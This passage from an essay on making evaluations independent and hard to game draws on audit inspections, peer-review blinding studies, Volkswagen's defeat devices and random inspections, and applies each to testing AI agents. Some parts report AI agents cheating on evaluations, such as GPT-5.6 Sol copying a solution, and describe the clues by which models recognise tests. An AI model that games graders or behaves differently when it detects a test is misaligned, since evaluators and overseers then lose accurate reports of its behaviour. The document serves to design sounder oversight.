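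George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects that something like this happened. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that a fall as large as the Big Four's would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. Since 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The board's new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for EY, the firm with the steepest fall. Kramer could not establish whether they had stayed out of decisions about EY.

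Audit firms can privately challenge draft findings before publication. The four reports were dated between 21 May and 22 July, whereas the previous year's four all had the same date. Kramer thinks the delay may mean that the board removed some findings, but admits that this is speculation.

The firms say their audits have improved, and EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Results had also begun to improve before the new board arrived. The deficiency rate for all inspected firms fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB. Inspectors also continued to find faults elsewhere, including in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected in 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). But none of this rules out special treatment for the Big Four. Inspectors might also have picked less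 risky audits in 2025, which would lower the rate without any change in audit quality or inspectors' strictness.

Other signs suggest the PCAOB has become more lenient. It brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). In September 2026 it eased its quality control standard for audit firms, as Cohn reported in *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* (2026).

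A second team would have to inspect the same audits to settle the question as the Gujarat researchers did. Comparing the draft reports with the published ones would be an easier check. The drafts are confidential by law, but Kramer notes that an audit firm may discuss them with its clients' audit committees, and he urges those committees to ask about them.

### Public rules and secret samples

Under all of these reforms, the company can still see the accounting standards. Managers need them to prepare the accounts, and investors need them to interpret the results. Auditors conceal which items they will examine, and sometimes when. International Standard on Auditing 240, which covers fraud, requires them to make some of their procedures unpredictable. The PCAOB has a similar rule, with examples such as testing amounts normally too small to attract attention, arriving unannounced at some sites,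 or visiting different locations from year to year.

Suppose managers have faked 60 of a company's 6,000 invoices. An auditor who picks 60 invoices at random has about a 45% chance of including at least one fake, and one who picks 300 has about a 95% chance. If the managers know in advance which invoices the auditor will pick, both chances fall to zero. A predictable method is nearly as bad, because if the auditor always checks only invoices above $1 million, the managers can keep every fake below that amount.

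Secret sampling would probably not have saved Enron's investors, because Andersen already knew about the partnerships and had advised on them. The case does show a drawback of public criteria, since Enron knew the 3% rule and designed deals around it, many of which had no real business purpose. But hiding the rule would have left honest companies unable to follow it. In 2003, the US accounting standard-setters instead changed the criterion to depend mainly on who would bear an entity's losses or receive its gains.

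The analogy with auditing supports telling an AI company the requirements its agent must meet while hiding the test cases. For example, the company should know that its model must refuse to help make a weapon, but the evaluator should keep the exact test requests secret.

Auditors can keep their samples secret more easily than AI evaluators can. A company produces new invoices every year, so knowing last year's sample is little help in cheating on the next audit. An AI evaluator usually has to write new test tasks, at some expense, once the old ones have leaked. The auditor's sample also comes from the transactions being audited, whereas test tasks only approximate the work that customers will later give the agent.

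### What writers on AI auditing take from finance

Raji and colleagues argue that Enron's accounts were false partly because its auditor, Andersen, also earned consulting fees from the company and feared losing it as a client. For AI, they propose an oversight board like the PCAOB that could require auditor rotation, punish auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. They cite a study in which auditors subject to PCAOB inspection did better work than those the PCAOB could not inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. They would also prefer a regulator or central fund to choose or pay the auditor, which goes further than Sarbanes–Oxley.

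Their examples from AI are mostly about control over an audit's scope and publication. Pymetrics, which sold AI hiring tools, helped frame the questions its auditors would ask. Its competitor HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and the publicity about it, and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the results. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group. A listed company has less control over its audit, because auditing standards largely determine what the auditor must cover and the company has to publish the auditor's opinion with its accounts.

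Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, develop the comparison into a detailed proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models. Private auditors would get access to confidential material such as training records and model internals, as financial auditors do with a company's books. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the non-profit's standards. Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms to keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They have not settled who should pay, and call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

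They want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that the body that oversees auditors needs the same protection. The PCAOB depends less on any one listed company because they all share its costs, but the SEC can still replace its board and cut its budget. An AI oversight body with government-approved standards could face similar pressure, especially if the government were also a large customer of the AI companies.

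Brundage and colleagues also write that "audit criteria should be protected against gaming". This makes more sense as a call to keep the test cases secret and to write criteria that are hard to satisfy in form only than as a call to keep the criteria secret, which would go against the practice of financial auditing. The 3% rule was too easy to satisfy in form only.

### Checking records and predicting behaviour

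The comparison with financial audit works best when an AI company makes a claim about something that has already happened, such as that it tested a model before release, that a safeguard was switched on in March, or that the version it tested is the version it sold. An auditor can check such claims against logs and other records, much as an accountant checks reported sales against invoices and bank statements. Brundage and colleagues include such checks in their definition of an audit. But they also want auditors to evaluate the systems themselves, which means estimating how a model will behave with new users and untested requests.

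Financial auditors also make some predictions, and they find this difficult. Accounts contain estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills. Failure to test an estimate properly was among the most common deficiencies inspectors found at BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025, according to Ho and Flook. A going-concern opinion is also a forecast, about whether a company can stay in business. Andersen approved Enron's accounts in early 2001 without a going-concern warning, and Enron was bankrupt by December.

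The bond ratings that rose when S&P changed who paid for them were also forecasts. This supports applying the lesson about payment to AI evaluators, even though their work is less like checking invoices than an auditor's is. If anything, an evaluator who wants to please a client has more freedom with a forecast, because it can't be checked against any record when it is made.

Predictions about AI also go out of date faster. A company's 2025 accounts will still describe 2025 ten years later, unless somebody finds an error. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the models and the software around them. They propose that each finding state the conditions it holds under and lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would return after a new release or a serious incident, and automated checks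 would run in between.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Financial auditors promise less, since auditing standards require only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of serious misstatement. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for advanced AI in general.

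Checking forecasts also requires outcomes to compare them with. Many companies go bankrupt every year, so researchers can count how often auditors had warned of it and how often companies survived after a warning. AI evaluators can do something similar for common failures, such as faulty code. For the rarest and most serious harms, there may be no past cases to check an evaluator's predictions against.

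## Anonymous authors and repeated decisions in academic peer review

Unlike financial auditors, many academic reviewers do not know whose work they are checking. In peer review, a journal editor or conference committee sends a paper to a few researchers in the same field, who criticise it and recommend whether to publish it. In single-blind review, the reviewers see the authors' names, but the authors do not see theirs. Double-blind review hides both sets of names. Open review covers several practices, such as telling authors who reviewed their paper, or publishing the reviews with or without names.

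Hiding reviewers' names protects reviewers from the authors. A junior researcher who criticises a powerful professor may need that professor's goodwill later, so anonymity helps separate the evaluator's interests from the producer's. Blinding, or hiding the authors' names, should prevent what *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* calls prestige bias, where reviewers think better of a paper because its author or institution is famous.

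### One conference with two groups of reviewers

In 2017, the organisers of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, tested how seeing authors' names and institutions affected reviewers. They randomly divided the reviewers into two equal groups, only one of which could see this information, and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*).

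The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then checked whether reviewers who saw the names favoured some papers more than those scores would predict. The odds that a reviewer who saw the names would recommend acceptance were 1.63 times as high if the paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it had an author from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if it had one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. Suppose blind reviewers rate two papers equally, and a reviewer who sees the names has a 30% chance of recommending the one from an ordinary institution. The chance for the one from Google would be about 47%.

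Some of this gap may come from which reviewers were assigned to which papers. WSDM reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. Those who saw authors' names bid for fewer papers (19.9 on average, against 24.9 for those who didn't) and favoured papers from top universities and companies. A reviewer who bids for a famous author's paper may already admire that author's work.

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) raises the more serious objection that this statistical test can report a bias at least half the time when none exists. This can happen because blind scores are a poor measure of quality. At WSDM, the scores two blind reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If Google's papers really are better on average, and the blind scores capture only part of the difference, the rest will look like favouritism.

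Tomkins and colleagues also acknowledged that knowing an author's record may help a reviewer judge the paper. They still recommended double-blind review, because unknown authors might otherwise be less likely to have the same work accepted. WSDM adopted it the next year.

### The same paper under a Nobel laureate's name

An experiment in finance did not need to measure quality, because every reviewer read the same paper. In *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), a journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author. The 313 reviewers who sent in reports had then received a copy that named only Smith, only Inoua, or nobody.

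| Name on the paper | Recommended "reject" | Recommended "accept" or "minor revision" |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper's figures and tables higher, though these were identical in every copy. The effect could easily decide whether a paper was published, since this journal had published 93% of the papers it sent back for revision after a first review.

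The experiment shows that an author's name can matter a great deal, but it used one paper and an extreme contrast between names. Smith and Inoua also helped run it, although random assignment and a preregistered plan limit how far that could have affected the result. When the invitation itself named Inoua, the unknown author, the reviewers who still agreed to read the paper were milder. The disadvantage compared with the anonymous version shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

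Studies of institutional prestige give less consistent results. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and found only weak evidence that the author's country or university affected the ratings. But *The present and future of peer review* reports that reviewers at a medical conference favoured prestigious American institutions when they could see affiliations. In an earlier trial with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, which Tomkins and colleagues describe, authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well whether or not reviewers knew who they were, while those in the middle did better when reviewers knew. Reviewers may be more impressed by a famous person than by a famous university.

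Removing the names does not always hide the authors. Tomkins and colleagues cite a program that identified authors 40–50% of the time, and about 80% of the time if they had published at least 100 papers. Human reviewers often guess wrong, but they may have seen an early version of the paper online. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011 partly for this reason, and partly because reviewers could not tell whether they had conflicts of interest without knowing who the authors were.

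### Two committees for the same paper

It can be hard to tell bias from inconsistency. In an experiment that Tomkins and colleagues recount, Peters and Ceci sent 12 published psychology papers back to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and obscure institutions. Editors and reviewers recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. The invented names may have hurt the papers, but the new reviewers may also have disagreed with the original ones.

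NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice measured how often that happens. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers randomly chose about 10% of submissions and gave each to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second. In the 2021 experiment, the authors were anonymous, and the committees did not know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

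| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The disagreement rate was only 23% because most papers were rejected by both committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 51%, so about half of the conference programme would have been different with other reviewers.

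A stricter conference would not have been more reliable. One committee in each pair picked 29 papers in total for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Many disagreements were over borderline papers. When the organisers later asked the senior reviewers involved, they replied in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases the committees valued the contribution differently, or one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Missing an incorrect proof falls under DeAngelo's first factor, the chance of finding a fault, and hiding the author's name does nothing to prevent it.

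Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from 2014 to estimate how much of the variation came from personal opinion. Their model divides each score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general strictness or leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. So about half of the variation left after correcting for strict and lenient reviewers was opinion that the paper's other reviewers did not share.

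They also checked how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Among the accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers, those with higher scores received more citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the pattern suggests that the reviewers were much better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

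Independent, blinded evaluators can therefore still be inaccurate. Blinding removes the advantage famous authors have, but it doesn't make reviewers more skilled. More reviewers per paper would help average out personal opinions, but wouldn't correct a mistake that most reviewers in the field would make.

Agreement does not prove accuracy either. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting their references. The committees would agree every time and still choose badly. Grading programs for AI agents can also be consistently wrong, as the CORE-Bench grader was. A NeurIPS-style check of an AI evaluation would therefore need two different graders and someone to examine the cases where they disagree.

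### Judging the method before the result exists

Reviewers may also favour a paper because they like its result. Suppose 20 research teams each test a treatment that does nothing. At the usual statistical threshold, about one will find an effect by chance. If journals publish that study and reject the other 19, readers will believe the treatment works, even though every team was honest.

A registered report prevents this by moving the main decision to before the researchers collect any data. They submit their question and method, and if the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The reviewers cannot favor a positive result because there is no result yet, and the researchers have less reason to adjust their analysis until it produces a positive result.

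Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues consider less selective publication and fewer false positives a plausible explanation. Studies were not randomly assigned to the two formats, so researchers may have used registered reports more often for hypotheses they doubted, which could explain some of the gap. Even so, a 96% success rate is hard to believe in any field that tests uncertain ideas.

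An AI company could make a similar commitment before it tests an agent. It would send outside reviewers its choice of tasks, the grader, the number of trials and the rule for combining their results, and promise to publish the score.

Checking the grader in advance would also remove an imbalance, since a company has less reason to look for mistakes in a grader that has given its model a high score. The repairs to CORE-Bench were justified, but Anthropic found the faults after its own model had scored poorly.

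The reviewers of such a plan would have to see some of the hidden data to judge whether the tasks were fair, which gives the answers another way to leak. If the company can run the test privately before it registers the plan, its promise to publish means little. A psychologist can abuse a registered report in the same way by secretly collecting the data first, but rerunning an AI test usually takes much less work than repeating an experiment on people.

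### Why STOC put the names back

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2023, and its *General Information* page for 2026 still announced double-blind review. The conference reversed the policy for 2027 because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers feared a flood of submissions, as well as talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own work.

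Under the new rules, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may be an author of more than five. Each paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains it. Reviews remain confidential, so the process is close to single-blind review of public papers.

These changes depend on one another, because an author cannot appear in a video and stay anonymous. The organisers also argue that authors should stand behind their work, that names make it easier to avoid conflicts of interest, and that reviewers can put a public paper into an AI tool without breaking confidentiality. Submissions to STOC still rose under the new rules, from about 800 in each of the two previous years to 1,665 on its public list for 2027, although there might have been even more without the limit of five.

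The video gives reviewers some evidence about whether an author understands the paper, which is hard to get from a text that an AI model may have written. But a proof can be correct even if the person who submitted it cannot explain it. STOC has a reason to care about both the author's understanding and the proof's correctness, because it exists partly for researchers to meet and learn from one another. These two concerns can conflict. STOC's *Call for Papers* calls the written submission "the primary object of review", while STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

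STOC gives up the protection that the WSDM organisers had recommended. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow supports named authors but worries that the videos will hurt non-native English speakers and make unconscious bias worse. The STOC organisers expect the videos to be most useful where a paper looks AI-generated and its authors may not understand it, but reviewers may be quicker to suspect an unknown author than a famous one.

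Authors can be held accountable without reviewers knowing their names when they decide. ICLR, another machine learning conference, keeps double-blind review but publishes the authors' names at the end, even for rejected papers. This gives authors a reason not to submit careless work while hiding their reputations from reviewers, but it cannot show whether they understand the paper. To check understanding and keep the paper's scoring anonymous, a conference could have one group score the paper and another watch the video, much as *Explain Your Code* uses separate judges for a student's program and oral exam. This would require more reviewers at a time when submissions are doubling.

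Other conferences have not settled on an answer. FOCS, which covers the same field as STOC, is surveying researchers about possible changes. The survey is open until January 2027 (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, *FOCS community survey*).

STOC also lets reviewers use AI, as long as they disclose it and make the judgment themselves. A trial at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned AI and others to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used AI, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help said they had gone beyond the limits. Because many reviewers broke the rules,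 the trial is better evidence about the effect of the rules than about the effect of AI use on reviews.

### Which human biases an AI judge might share

Reviewers' choice of which papers to review complicated the WSDM results. Most AI evaluations don't have this problem, because an AI judge grades whatever the evaluator gives it. Fear of offending a powerful author doesn't affect an AI judge either. But hiding the judge's identity from the producer still helps, since a company that knows which model will grade its agent can train the agent to write in a style that model scores highly.

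Prestige bias could well carry over to AI judges, because they have learned from large amounts of human writing, including many opinions about well-known models. An evaluator could easily copy Huber and colleagues' design to test for this, by giving a judge the same piece of work many times, labelled with the name of a leading model, an obscure one or none, and comparing the scores. Because the work is identical, any consistent difference must come from the label. Huber and colleagues used only one paper, but the evaluator could repeat the test with thousands of pieces of work.

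If the label makes a difference, the evaluator can remove it. The model may still be identifiable from its style, much as a program can often identify who wrote an anonymous paper.

### Hiding the author without hiding the work

Blinding can mean hiding who made the work, how they made it, or both. Knowing which model an AI agent uses rarely helps a judge decide whether a calendar program it wrote is correct, but the record of how the agent worked may be the only evidence of cheating.

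Suppose an agent copies a correct calendar program that an earlier trial left in the workspace's version history. The program passes every test, including tests the agent has never seen, and reading the code reveals nothing wrong. Only the transcript shows that the agent opened the old version, so a judge who sees just the final program will pass it. That does no harm if the customer only wants a working calendar, but it is misleading if the score is meant to predict how the agent will do on a new problem, where there is nothing to copy. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by reading records of this kind.

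STOC's organisers face much the same difficulty when a proof is correct but its author may not understand it. They could examine the author's understanding only by giving up anonymity. An AI evaluator has an easier choice, because software can delete a model's name from a transcript without changing the record of its actions.

A transcript can still mislead a judge, who might believe the agent's claims, such as having checked every leap year, without looking at the result. One precaution is to grade in stages. One judge scores the final program without seeing the transcript, and the evaluator records that score. Another judge then reads the transcript with the names removed, looks only for broken rules, and must point to the step where the agent broke one. This prevents the agent's explanations from raising its score while still allowing it to lose the score for cheating.

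Evidence from WSDM slightly supports this order. After the reviewers had entered their scores, the organisers showed everyone the authors' names for the final discussion. Reviewers who had been blind until then changed 41 scores, and those who had known the names all along changed 32, a difference that chance could easily explain. The blind reviewers did not move noticeably closer to the average score either. With so few changes, the comparison could have missed a modest effect, but there was no sign that revealing the names late undid the benefit of hiding them early.

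## Volkswagen's emissions tests and the value of unannounced inspection

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board decided whether Volkswagen's diesel cars met the pollution limits, and the company could not change their decisions. Yet starting with the 2009 models, the agencies approved cars that emitted far more than the limit on the road, because Volkswagen knew too much about the test.

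In the standard test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule lets regulators compare cars fairly, but it also lets carmakers prepare, and Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of clues, which included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When the clues matched a test, the software fully applied the car's controls on nitrogen oxides, gases that can aggravate asthma. In ordinary driving it weakened those controls, and emissions were up to 40 times the limit. US law calls such software a "defeat device" and bans it.

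The engineers began designing the engine in 2006, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. They turned to test-detecting software when they realised they could not meet the new American limits and still attract enough buyers. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some cars, and the engineers suspected that running in test mode was overstressing the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. They also began using the steering angle to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen told regulators that the update would improve durability and emissions.

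The regulators' interests were separate from Volkswagen's, and Volkswagen did not control the verdict, but it knew in advance how its cars would be tested. Carmakers had to know the limit on nitrogen oxides, since their cars were judged against it, but the regulators had also published every change of speed in the test, which carmakers did not need to know.

### Three diesel cars in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary traffic. The award for the project was about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, on motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres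 between California and Washington State.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides on these routes, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. When the California regulator tested the same two cars in its laboratory, they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, roughly half the limit or less. Cold engines could not explain the gap, because they pollute more than warm ones and the road tests started with warm engines.

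The third car mostly stayed within the limit, so it was possible for a car to pass on these routes with these instruments. But on the mountain road it too emitted about ten times the limit. A high reading in demanding conditions was therefore weak evidence of cheating by itself, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars.

Regulators already knew that laboratory results could be misleading. The European Commission had set up a working group on road testing in January 2011 because diesel cars emitted much more on the road than in the official test (*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427*, 2016). The discrepancy had several possible innocent explanations, and Volkswagen could offer them one after another. For over 18 months it gave American regulators data and presentations blaming technical problems, while the regulators tested cars themselves and asked more specific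 questions.

Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained defeat devices, after the regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The first notice covered about 482,000 American cars, and the total rose to roughly 590,000 when the EPA added models with larger engines. Volkswagen's *The Emissions Issue* puts the worldwide total at around eleven million vehicles. The scandal cost the company over $34 billion, according to ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate*.

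Repeating the measurements, as in Gujarat, would not have exposed the problem, because Volkswagen's laboratory readings were accurate and a second laboratory running the same schedule would have confirmed them. In DeAngelo's terms, the regulators were willing to report a fault but had almost no chance of finding this one until somebody changed the test method.

### Testing on real roads

Within a week of its first notice, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The European Union went further and added a road test to the laboratory test, for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars a year later.

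The rules for this test are public, but they set a range of conditions instead of a fixed schedule. *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions* (Suarez-Bertoa, Valverde and colleagues, 2019) lists some of them: the drive must last 90 to 120 minutes, with the distance split roughly equally between town, country and motorway, and the temperature may be anywhere from −7 to 35°C. Traffic and the driver make each run different, so matching a memorised pattern of speeds no longer works. At first carmakers could choose a limit of 168 milligrams per kilometre, which is 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. The multiple later fell to 1.43, to allow for the lower precision of portable instruments.

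Road emissions then dropped sharply. In *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon* (2025), Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues followed cars on Slovenian roads and sampled their exhaust plumes, usually for about a minute and a half per car. Median nitrogen oxide emissions per kilogram of fuel were 86% lower for diesels approved under the road test than for the generation just before it. Neither the drivers, who had not volunteered their cars, nor the carmakers could prepare for the measurements.

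Newer cars might be cleaner for other reasons, such as better catalysts or carmakers' fear of another scandal. A stricter limit cannot explain the drop, because both generations had the same laboratory limit. Age is not a good explanation either, because the researchers also measured high emissions from the older generation in 2017, when those cars were nearly new. Earlier reductions in the limit had achieved much less. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025), which draws on roadside measurements from across Europe, notes that emissions from new diesels rose for a long time while the limits fell.

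The new test was also part of the reason catalysts improved. *On-Road Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles* (Valverde Morales, Clairotte and colleagues, 2020) concludes that carmakers had to fit effective exhaust treatment to pass the test across a wide range of driving. Some of the technology already existed, but under the old test carmakers gained little by making it work well on the road.

The road test also has gaps. A single drive cannot cover all weather and traffic, so the Commission's regulation also calls for testing cars already in use. The test had no limit for carbon monoxide, and Suarez-Bertoa and colleagues measured up to 7.5 times as much of it when they drove more aggressively. The instruments attach to the exhaust pipe and connect to the car's data network, so software might still detect them. The new rules also do not apply to older cars. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate*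 (2025) estimates that 16 million diesels with suspicious emissions, from all manufacturers, were still on the road in Europe and the United Kingdom.

### Whether to announce where the check will be

Regulators can check only a small part of what a car will do, so they must decide how much to reveal about which part. The economist Edward Lazear studied this choice using police and speeding drivers. In his model, police can watch only some stretches of a road, and a driver speeds wherever the gain exceeds the expected fine. If the police hide, the expected fine is the same everywhere:

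expected fine per mile = (share of the road watched) × (fine if caught)

If they announce their positions, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else.

Suppose a road is 100 miles long, the fine is $100, and speeding saves every driver $5 worth of time per mile. The result depends on how many miles the police can watch:

| Miles watched | Expected fine per mile if hidden | Speeding if hidden | Speeding if announced |
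|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | Nowhere | On 90 miles |
| 2 | $2 | On all 100 miles | On 98 miles |

If ten miles of the road are watched, keeping the positions secret works much better, because drivers could be caught anywhere. If only two miles are watched, the risk of being caught is too low to change anybody's behaviour, so it is better to announce the positions and at least make those two miles safe.

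In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares telling students exactly what a school exam will cover to telling drivers where the police are. He concludes that announcing the content works better for students who find learning difficult, because they may learn nothing if they could be asked about anything. Abler students learn more when schools are less specific about what they will test.

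The case for announcing where police are is weaker when drivers differ in how much they gain from speeding. If hidden police watch two miles of the road, they deter every driver who gains less than $2 per mile from speeding anywhere on it. Announcing their location removes only 2% of the speeding. If all drivers cover the same distance, hiding is therefore better when more than 2% of them gain less than $2 per mile.

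*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional periods of intense policing can be the best use of limited officers. In the example, police who can watch an average of two miles a day could watch six miles every third day and none on the others. If they announce the day but not the miles, the expected fine on that day is $6, and nobody speeds on one day in three. An AI evaluator with a small budget could similarly examine one release in depth instead of running a few shallow tests on every release.

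Lazear's students still learn something when they study only the announced topics, and drivers who slow down for an announced patrol make that stretch of road safer. Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during laboratory tests, but this did almost nothing for air quality on the road. Announcing a check is useful only if good behaviour during the check has value in itself or carries over to behaviour outside it.

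Secret checks also fail if the producer can detect them. Suppose the police secretly watch ten miles of road, but drivers have a device that detects patrols 60% of the time. The expected fine for speeding when the device is silent falls from $10 to $4 per mile, which is less than the $5 gain, so drivers will speed everywhere except where the device warns them. The police would have to watch more miles or make their cars harder to detect. Company auditors keep their samples secret for the same reason, but the invoices they check can't detect an audit.

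### What more inspections achieved

A second experiment in Gujarat tested whether more frequent inspections would help. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen set of plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Those plants improved their compliance only slightly. An earlier version of the paper reports that they were more than twice as likely to be cited for violations, but the regulator found no additional plants with emissions over five times the limit.

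The likely reason is that the regulator had already been targeting the worst plants. When it could choose where to inspect, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate, from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment rather than a direct comparison, that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. Their model also suggests that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, so better measurement would have helped it choose.

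Lazear's formula may also explain part of this. The Board rarely imposed serious penalties on plants only slightly over the limit, so their expected penalty stayed very small even when their chance of an inspection doubled.

Random inspections worked better in California. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces in hazardous industries that the state's safety agency had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones it could have picked but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. Inspectors could order an employer to fix an unguarded machine, which is much easier than rebuilding a factory's waste treatment. Both experiments used random selection, so the difference in how hard the problems were to fix may matter more.

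These studies compare more inspection with less, so they do not test whether surprise matters. The best evidence on that comes from Denmark, where Lars Ehlers and colleagues randomly assigned public hospitals to announced or unannounced quality inspections. Their 2017 results showed that unannounced inspections were no better at finding problems.

The hospitals had less opportunity than Volkswagen to behave differently during an inspection, which may explain why that result seems to conflict with the Volkswagen case. The inspections covered areas such as procedures and record-keeping, which a hospital cannot easily change for a few days, and hospitals that expect regular inspections may keep them in order anyway. A car can change its behaviour instantly for a test and change back when the test ends. Surprise should therefore matter most when the producer can easily behave one way during a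 check and another way afterwards, as Gujarat's factories could with their filters.

### When AI models recognise a test

An AI agent can also change its behaviour instantly. To act differently in tests, it must first be able to tell them from ordinary work. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though not quite as well as people could. Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards (reports on new models) in 2025 and 2026 that describe models writing in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test. Some newer models show more signs of this than the ones they replaced.

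An AI model can recognize a test from different clues than Volkswagen's software used. A test scenario may contain a suspiciously convenient temptation, such as an unprotected password next to a memo about a secret plan. The company in the scenario may have an obviously invented name, or the folder may hold only the six files needed for the task. Published benchmarks are even easier to recognize, because their questions may have been in the model's training data.

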